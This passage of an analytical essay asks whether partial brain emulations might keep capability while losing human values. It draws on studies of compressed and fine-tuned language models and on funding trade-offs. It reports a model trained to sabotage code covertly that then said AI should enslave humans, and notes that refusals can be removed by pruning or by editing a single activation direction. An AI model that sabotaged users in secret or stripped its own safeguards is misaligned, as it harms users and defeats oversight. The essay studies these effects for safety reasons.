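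| The story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| The structure (three options in place of two) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 0.19 | 0.15 | None |

Human-like choices clearly carried over to a new story and a new structure. The result for logical reasoning is less impressive. The questions came from a law school admission test. If every response was a choice among five answers, as on the real test, assigning equal probability to each would have given 0.20. But Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment absent from its training, including moral decisions and economic games.

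In a stricter test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur respond to its own earlier choices instead of a real participant's. One of the tasks distinguishes two ways of learning. A player chooses a spaceship, which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and may find treasure there. Some people repeat whichever choice last led to treasure, while others work out which ship is most likely to reach the better planet. Centaur's simulated players showed a similar mixture. In another experiment, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35%. Human participants had shown a similar difference. Training also made Centaur's internal activity better at predicting the brain activity of people doing versions of the spaceship task with other cover stories, although the training included no brain data.

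These results are encouraging for restoring human values by imitation, since the training seems to have captured something more general than a list of answers. However, the experiments were mostly short and low-stakes. Predicting a choice is also different from being disposed to make it, so Centaur could correctly predict that a player will share her winnings without itself being inclined to share.

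Critics doubt that Centaur resembles a mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models human behaviour without modelling cognition, and that the same method would work on almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not humans produced the data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur reproduces the mixture of strategies in the spaceship task without any explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. A large network might have learned such a mechanism without anyone building it in, so Centaur may still have one. But if it reproduces human choices through a process unlike ours, its choices could stop resembling ours in situations far from the training data, including most of those that matter for safety.

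### What language models have learned from us

Language models are a much larger test of imitation. Byrnes calls them a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know. They become highly capable by learning to predict what people write, although they contain no copied neurons and only loosely resemble a brain. A crude brain copy could presumably gain a great deal of ability in the same way.

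Imitation has been less successful at producing good conduct. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that one language model without safety training gave unsafe responses 22.8% of the time. Two larger models did so 24.2% and 15.8% of the time, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Unsafe responses are unsurprising because the human writing that models imitate includes threats and scams as well as apologies. Much of the good behaviour that users see comes from training that developers add afterwards.

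A team could avoid some of this by training a copy only on the words and actions of one woman who is kind. But she would have produced far less data than the whole internet, so the copy would probably rely on other people's data for whatever hers left out.

### Making a trained network coarser

Nobody can blur a human brain step by step to see whether ability or decency goes first. Researchers can do this with a language model, and often do, because smaller models are cheaper to run. They use three main methods:

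- **Quantization** stores each number in the network with less precision. Eight bits allow 256 values, four bits allow 16 and three bits allow eight.
- **Pruning** deletes connections or larger parts of the network.
- **Distillation** trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one.

Quantization is a little like a brain scan that measures every synapse slightly wrongly, and pruning is a little like a scan that misses some synapses. Distillation is closer to using behavioural data to fill gaps in a scan.

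Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, measured how compressing language models affects their ability and eight aspects of their trustworthiness, such as fairness and ethics. When a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was reduced to four bits, no aspect fell by as much as five points, and fairness and ethics improved. At three bits, a model compressed with a quantization method called AWQ still did well on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but became less trustworthy in several ways. With another method, GPTQ, the worst-affected aspect fell by more than 50 points. The three-bit AWQ model is an artificial counterpart to a copy in the dip, because it stayed fairly capable but behaved worse.

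Later studies have not found a consistent danger point. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports that quantizing Qwen2.5 models with GPTQ, at precisions from eight bits down to three, caused no systematic loss of trustworthiness. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found a more complicated pattern in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. In one of their tests, the model has to answer questions that the text doesn't settle. For example, it reads that a man and a woman have applied for an engineering job, and has to say which of them is bad at maths. It should reply that it can't tell. Another test prompts the model for toxic text about particular groups. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters.

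| Version | Exam score (MMLU) | Stereotyping score (0 is best) | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 3.8 | 88.9% |
| 8-bit GPTQ | 62.9% | 5.9 | 89.4% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 64.8% | 7.0 | 76.6% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 42.6% | 13.0 | 52.4% |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activity | 47.5% | 2.3 | 24.8% |

Four-bit AWQ nearly doubled the stereotyping score while slightly raising the exam score, so anyone who checked only the exam would have thought the smaller model was as good as the original. The same treatment lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's exam score by about one point and made it slightly less prone to stereotypes, so the effect depends on the model. Marcuzzi and colleagues ran each test once.

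The model in the last row of the table lost a lot of ability and also became less toxic and less prone to stereotypes. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that heavy quantization made models worse at following instructions and giving useful answers, which also makes them worse at following unpleasant instructions. In an extreme case from *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), SmoothQuant cut Gemma 7B's accuracy on a test of bias from 59% to 1.5%. Its bias scores hardly changed, but it could do almost nothing. This loss of ability resembles the diffuse damage of advanced Alzheimer's disease more than EVR's injury.

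Apparent improvements can have other causes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that when quantized models seem less biased, it is often only because they decline to answer more questions. It also cites a case in which a different kind of compression seemed to reduce a model's refusals when researchers searched the replies for key phrases, but not when a trained classifier judged them.

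Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes two earlier findings about quantization. Dutta and colleagues found that 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong even when overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. Answers a model had been unsure of were 3 to 11 times as likely to change. A copy of a nurse could likewise have the same average score for kindness as the original but treat badly some patients the original treated well.

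### Missing parts and small successors

Pruning usually does more damage than quantization. *UniComp* (2026) reports that one method of removing half the connections from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model preserved about 84% of its original knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score. Four-bit AWQ quantization preserved nearly all of its knowledge score and 87% of its reasoning score. A brain copy with many missing connections might similarly appear knowledgeable long before it could work out anything new. That would raise the capability threshold for reasoning, the most worrying kind of ability.

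Pruning can also disrupt a model's learned refusal of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues had traced refusals to a single direction in a model's internal activity. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that pruning sometimes moves this direction, whereas quantization largely preserves it. The models in which it moved also became less safe. This is a correlation in a selected group of models, but it suggests how damage that spares much of a network can still change its behavior if that behavior depends on one small shared component.

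Deleting parts of a network can also improve its conduct. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* describes a method that repeatedly finds and removes the parameters most responsible for unsafe output. Deleting 3% of the network evenly in a single pass reduced its usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70 for a modest gain in safety, but the repeated, targeted method balanced usefulness and safety much better. The makers of a brain copy might be able to remove a tendency to cruelty in the same way, but they would need a good test for cruelty to know which parts to delete.

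Results for distillation are mixed. Marcuzzi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Xu and Hu in which distillation steadily reduced toxicity, and a 2023 study by Gonçalves and Strubell in which it reduced bias but made the models less effective. Both used small models that are now old. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that methods that train newer models to reason in fewer words often made some aspect of trustworthiness worse. It conjectures that the new training partly overwrites the old safety training, or that a model with less room to reason has fewer chances to detect that it is about to do harm.

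The compression experiments show that compression can affect ability and trained-in conduct differently, and that exam scores won't always reveal the difference. They don't show that conduct usually fails first. Mild compression often leaves both nearly intact, and severe compression often ruins both. In the terms of Model 2, the gap between the thresholds varies with the compressed model and the compression method, and sometimes there may be no gap.

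### Narrow training with broad effects

Compression degrades a network without teaching it anything new, except in distillation. Training a copy to fill its gaps does teach it something, and this could change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model didn't do this.

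The flawed code alone did not cause the change. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same sort of code, but its answers elsewhere stayed normal. The change seems to have come from the model's impression of the kind of assistant who would secretly sabotage someone's program. An employer who trained a copied accountant to hide fees from clients might therefore change how she behaved towards everyone, whereas training her to add up correctly would not imply that she is dishonest.

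*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that even harmless additional training could weaken a model's safety, by disturbing a small number of important directions in its parameters. Nothing in the new training rewarded the model for staying safe. A team training a copy to correct its arithmetic could weaken its safety in the same way.

Broad effects could also help. If a few thousand examples of sabotage can make a model behave worse in general, a similar number of good examples might improve its behavior just as broadly. The 2,400 examples that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 seem to have had this effect, since they improved its conduct across a varied audit. A team that included evidence of a person's kindness when filling gaps in an emulation might restore more of that person's character than the evidence directly covered.

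Freezing every part the team had measured and training only the rest may not be enough to keep the emulation safe. In Centaur, all of Llama's original parameters stayed unchanged, yet a small trained addition changed the model's choices across a wide range of experiments. Similarly, an accurately copied hypothalamus could keep sending the right signals to a cortex that no longer responded to them after training.

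### Trained-in manners and human drives

The analogy between these networks and a partial brain copy is weak. The experiments mostly measured stereotypes, toxicity and refusals, which are patterns in what a model writes. More stereotyped answers after quantization don't necessarily mean that a model's goals have changed. Marcuzzi and colleagues say that their work doesn't establish what causes the changes they saw.

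Most of the experiments also damaged a finished network, whereas a brain project would start with an incomplete copy and train it until it worked. Rounding off a network's numbers can show which properties coarse errors destroy, but it shows much less about which ones would return if the network were then trained to do a job such as accounting. The studies of additional training are closer to what a brain project would do, although their models were already capable before that training.

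The most important difference may be how deeply the values are ingrained. Developers teach a language model most of its good behavior after it has learned nearly everything else, and engineers can sometimes switch off its refusals by editing a single direction in its activations. A person's concern for others develops throughout childhood. If Byrnes is right, it also has a permanent source in the steering subsystem, which keeps rewarding some actions and punishing others. A copy with an accurate steering subsystem might recover from careless training, because it would still feel bad when it hurt someone and could learn from that. Human values in such a copy could be much more robust than the experiments on language models suggest.

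A copy of the cortex alone would have no such source of correction. Any kindness it had would consist of habits and knowledge the original person had acquired, and further training could overwrite these much as it overwrites a language model's good behavior. The experiments therefore apply most to a cortex copied without human drives, which is also the partial copy that Byrnes's theory gives most reason to fear.

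## What the shape of the risk implies for brain research

If the dip is real, and a cortex copied without human drives is as dangerous as Byrnes's theory suggests, a funder must still decide whether to pay for research that might eventually produce a faithful copy but could produce something more dangerous long before that. People who accept the dip give very different advice, mostly because they make different guesses about how often such projects finish and what others will do in the meantime.

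### A break-even calculation

Take an illustrative project with invented odds. It has a 5% chance of reaching a faithful copy and a 60% chance of stalling at a partial copy that somebody can use. In the other 35% of cases it produces nothing usable, which counts as zero. If success is worth *B* and stalling does harm *H*, the project's expected value is:

0.05*B* − 0.60*H*

This is positive only if *B* is more than 12 times *H*. If stalling would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, success would have to lower it by more than 12 points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% must then reject the project, because success could lower it by at most 5 points. Someone who puts it at 80% could accept the project if they thought a faithful copy would lower the risk by more than 12 points.

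The break-even figure is very sensitive to the chance of finishing. It is 5.5 for a project with a 10% chance of success and a 55% chance of stalling, but 64 for one with a 1% chance of success and a 64% chance of stalling. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so there is no track record to show which of these a laboratory's project resembles, and two careful people could arrive at break-even figures for the same project that differ by a factor of more than ten.

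They might also disagree about *H*. According to the 2026 post against emulation research, most of the harm would come from hastening powerful AI, but hastening a disaster is different from making it more likely. If AI arrives two years sooner, people lose two years of preparation. Those years matter a great deal to someone who thinks alignment research is making progress, while someone who expects it to fail anyway would mainly regret losing two more years of ordinary life.

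### If others would reach the middle anyway

Somebody else might make an equally usable partial copy at about the same time. If the chance of that is *q*, the project is responsible for only a fraction 1 − *q* of the harm, and the break-even figure becomes 12(1 − *q*).

| Chance that others get there anyway | Success must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 times the harm |
| 50% | 6 times the harm |
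| 90% | 1.2 times the harm |

Laboratories can easily abuse this reasoning. If three of them each assume that the other two will go ahead, all three may proceed, even though stopping together would have avoided the harm. A government able to restrain all three should set *q* to zero. A rival who would have arrived ten years later also doesn't excuse the harm a project does during those ten years.

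According to the 2026 post, ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial copies any time soon, because the work is so hard. On this view most of the danger comes from people who aim at emulation and choose their research accordingly, so *q* is low. The existence of a reckless rival is not much reassurance either, the post argues, because an unusually insightful team might get further than its rivals and still fail to finish, leaving AI developers with better material to use. The post makes one exception: if another group already has the brain's dangerous algorithms, *q* would be close to one and the project would need very little upside to be worthwhile.

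### What the workshops advised

Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would offer a safer route to AGI. One reason she gives is that people could use their knowledge of human psychology to choose whom to emulate and to design institutions that give the emulations good incentives. Another is that many fast copies of the emulations could monitor later, less human machines.

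Two years later, a workshop gave advice that sounds like the opposite. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, held the two-day workshop after the 2011 summit. The participants' collective best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology, even though they gave humanity roughly a 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, which left plenty of room for emulation to improve the odds.

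The group used timing as the tiebreaker. They thought that pushing emulation technology would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that sooner was probably worse. They also expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation. In its account, the institute acknowledged that the exercise had many shortcomings and presented the verdict as provisional. A reader asked whether the same argument also weighed against speeding up de novo AI, and was told that it did.

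The two results are compatible because a person can think the world would be safer if emulations arrived first and also think that pushing for them would probably produce something else. In terms of the break-even example, the 2009 poll was about *B*, while the 2011 group also had to consider how likely a push was to stop at intermediate fidelity.

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford, prompted by fears that AGI might arrive sooner than people had assumed. According to the organisers, a push on emulation would help only if AGI was not about to arrive, a concerted effort could speed emulation up considerably, and that effort did not create other risks. They also noted that earlier discussions had reached no consensus on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would boost AGI without helping safety.

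Speakers at the meeting disagreed about the second condition. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human within five years, while Robin Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin sometime in the next century. Someone who believed McIntyre might see emulation as an urgent safeguard against AI, but on Hanson's timetable it would probably come too late.

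A second Foresight meeting, in Berkeley in 2024, compared several approaches. Rao records rough estimates that the participants offered for comparison, without full agreement:

| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed human emulation | $2–4 billion | About 10 years |
| Coarse human emulation | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Coarse mouse emulation | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Building social traits into AI | $1 million | 3 years |

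The figures are very loose, and the working group on coarse emulation, for instance, allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model. But the figures show how money could draw a field towards intermediate fidelity, since a coarse emulation looked cheaper and quicker than a detailed one. The working group on detailed emulation called its own approach safer than the coarse one, which fits the J-curve, though its members had an obvious interest in saying so. Foresight nevertheless planned a $1 million prize for a coarse emulation of a mouse brain. An emulated mouse would be harmless, but the methods for making one might work on larger brains.

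The participants recognised the spillover problem. Their list of risks for brain-like AGI includes faster development of unaligned AGI by the same research programme. They did not state this risk as plainly for detailed emulation, where they worried more about technical difficulty and finishing too late.

None of these gatherings was a survey of neuroscientists or AI researchers. The people who came already thought emulation merited a two-day meeting, and Foresight funds research on it. The 2011 verdict is therefore more striking, since it went against a technology that people in the same circle had found attractive.

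### Choosing what to speed up

"Brain research" covers a great many activities, and a funder need not support or oppose all of them. *Superintelligence 27* summarises the circumstances in which Bostrom thought promoting emulation would look better:

- People seem unlikely to solve the problem of controlling AI by themselves.
- Neuromorphic AI, a second transition from emulations to de novo AI, and a world of many competing powers are all lesser worries.
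- Emulation and de novo AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time.
- It is best for superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late.

The condition about timing presumably matters because a push can change which technology arrives first only if the race is close. A close race was more plausible when Bostrom wrote than it is now, with de novo AI far ahead. Pessimism about control persists, but the 2011 workshop shows that pessimism alone need not lead people to favour emulation. Values matter too. According to the summary, someone who gives priority to people already alive has more reason to want speed, because advanced technology might save those people from dying of old age.

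Eth looked for a technology that would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. De novo AI depends on computing hardware and AI research, neuromorphic AI on hardware and neuroscience, and emulation on hardware, neuroscience and, he argues, nanoscale neural probes. Large numbers of these probes would work inside a living brain and could record what happens within individual synapses. Because much of the brain's information processing takes place at that scale, Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without them. Neuromorphic AI could be built without them, so he concludes that developing probes would favour emulation.

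However, probes would also help neuroscientists work out how circuits function, as Eth acknowledges, and a neuromorphic AI developer would want that knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without probes the chance of arriving first is 80% for de novo AI, 20% for neuromorphic AI and zero for emulation. With probes, the chances become 70%, 25% and 5%. In this example, probes give emulation a chance of arriving first, but they also raise the chance for neuromorphic AI, which Eth's test does not allow.

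Many people now hope to do without probes. At the 2023 meeting, Logan Collins suggested that a single purpose-built X-ray facility could image an entire human brain in about a year, and Zanichelli and colleagues want to infer how neurons behave from their structure. Probes lose their special status if such methods are enough. But if Eth is right that these methods will miss something essential, the projects that rely on them are the most likely to stall at intermediate fidelity.

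Eckersley and Sandberg considered the order in which scanning, modelling and computing power mature. If computing comes last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and their numbers will grow as computers improve. If modelling comes last, laboratories may already have a store of scanned brains, and emulations of many different people could start running soon after the first model works. They tentatively preferred that scanning come first because of that larger starting population.

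The dip is a reason to hesitate over that advice. If scans are stored before there is a good model, people could use them to make partial copies by filling in the gaps.

Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, while computers are slow, whereas participants in the 2011 workshop thought an early arrival was worse. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the participants were concerned with the superintelligence that might follow emulation, while Eckersley and Sandberg were concerned with how abruptly emulations would change the world. Computers have become much faster since 2014, so part of the advantage they hoped for is already gone, at least for any partial copy that needs far less computing power than a whole brain.

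Selective support seems best justified for work on the brain's drives, because that work would help people build safer machines even if nobody ever finished an emulation. This reason doesn't apply to probes or to faster scanning in general.

### Crossing the middle in secret

If the danger lies in what other people do with partial results, a project could try to keep those results secret. For example, one large, well-funded laboratory could publish nothing until it has a faithful copy. If *p* is its chance of success and *r* is the chance that its results leak if it stalls, the break-even figure is 0.60*r*/*p*. With *p* still at 5%, reducing *r* from 100% to 50% lowers the figure from 12 to 6. But if secrecy also halves *p*, the figure returns to 12, and if *p* falls to 1%, it rises to 30.

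The 2026 post argues that secrecy would fail both because staff leave and take their methods with them, and because researchers who cut themselves off find a very hard problem even harder. The author sees the same pattern in the history of AI safety, where researchers who worked openly with the ideas behind advanced AI helped to speed it up, while those who avoided them didn't learn enough to make it safe. This is one person's reading of a disputed history, but people who favour emulation also tend to describe a project that would be difficult to hide. Participants in the 2023 meeting thought it would need a fairly big organisation drawing on several disciplines. In 2024 Juan Benet, of the technology company Protocol Labs, compared the effort required to the Apollo missions and the Manhattan Project, and called for rapid sharing of data across the field. The Manhattan Project was enormous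 and secret, but Soviet spies still obtained designs for the bomb.

A more ingenious plan is to copy a brain without understanding it. In the purest version, a laboratory would scan every atom of a brain, simulate them all and extract no general principles. If the simulation failed, the laboratory would close and share nothing. The author accepts that this is logically possible but doubts it could work in practice. Simulating atoms would take far too much computing power, and almost every proposal for reducing that computation involves a simplified model of a neuron or circuit, which is the kind of knowledge the laboratory meant to avoid. Even a laboratory that only copied would have invented tools that work equally well on a small piece of cortex.

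The author admits giving little argument that pure copying would fail. The point about tools is harder to dismiss. The laboratory could still choose not to make a partial copy, but safety would depend on how long everyone else with access to the tools did the same.

Secrecy also conflicts with the advice of Eckersley and Sandberg, who tentatively favoured open science and free software. They thought openness would make emulation safer if people could keep the computers running emulations secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they couldn't. Their reasoning concerns the theft of computing time or emulated minds. Secure computers offer little protection against the danger described in the 2026 post, because an AI company doesn't need to steal a learning rule that neuroscientists have published.

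### Flourish and the pace of de novo AI

All these plans would take years, and by then de novo AI may be so powerful that the order in which brain technologies mature hardly matters. Companies would also have little reason to pay for emulating a whole person if other machines were cheaper. Jacob Cannell told the 2023 meeting that emulation would have to cost no more than AGI to be economically viable.

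There is still a strong reason to fund work on emulating part of the brain. A child learns a language from far fewer words than a language model needs, and a brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. If researchers found the learning method behind either ability, AI companies could add it to their existing systems, and they have the computers to try it at scale within weeks. Rapid progress in AI therefore makes a partial copy less likely to be the first dangerous machine, but it could also make a useful piece of the brain more dangerous once somebody finds one.

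At least one company is developing AI models inspired by the human brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that investors valued the start-up at $2.5 billion in June 2026. Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided about a fifth of the round, and other backers included GV, an investment arm of Google's parent company. Flourish aims for its models to use much less power than large language models. It claims that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information.

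That could describe a search for efficient engineering with little interest in how people think. But according to the 2026 post, one of the company's neuroscientists has said that it wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. If so, Flourish is looking for what the post's author most fears, and it has $500 million, 25 times the $20 million that Foresight proposed to spend on all its emulation grants and prizes. That funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, which is some evidence that *q* is well above zero, but it doesn't show that the brain has one core algorithm or that Flourish will find it.

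The record so far gives some reason to doubt that brain research will contribute much to AI. According to the 2026 post, few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience into AI, because neuroscience is hard and hasn't got very far. Another explanation is that AI developers can reach the same abilities by other means, in which case better neuroscience would add little. Both explanations fit this record, so we can't use it to tell which is right. A clear success at Flourish would be strong evidence against the second, more comforting explanation.

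The break-even calculation doesn't suit a company like Flourish. It compares the harm of stalling at a partial copy with the benefit of reaching a faithful one, and Flourish's reported plans don't involve copying a person. A company that sells brain-like AI would be aiming for the intermediate fidelity at which an emulation project risks getting stuck.
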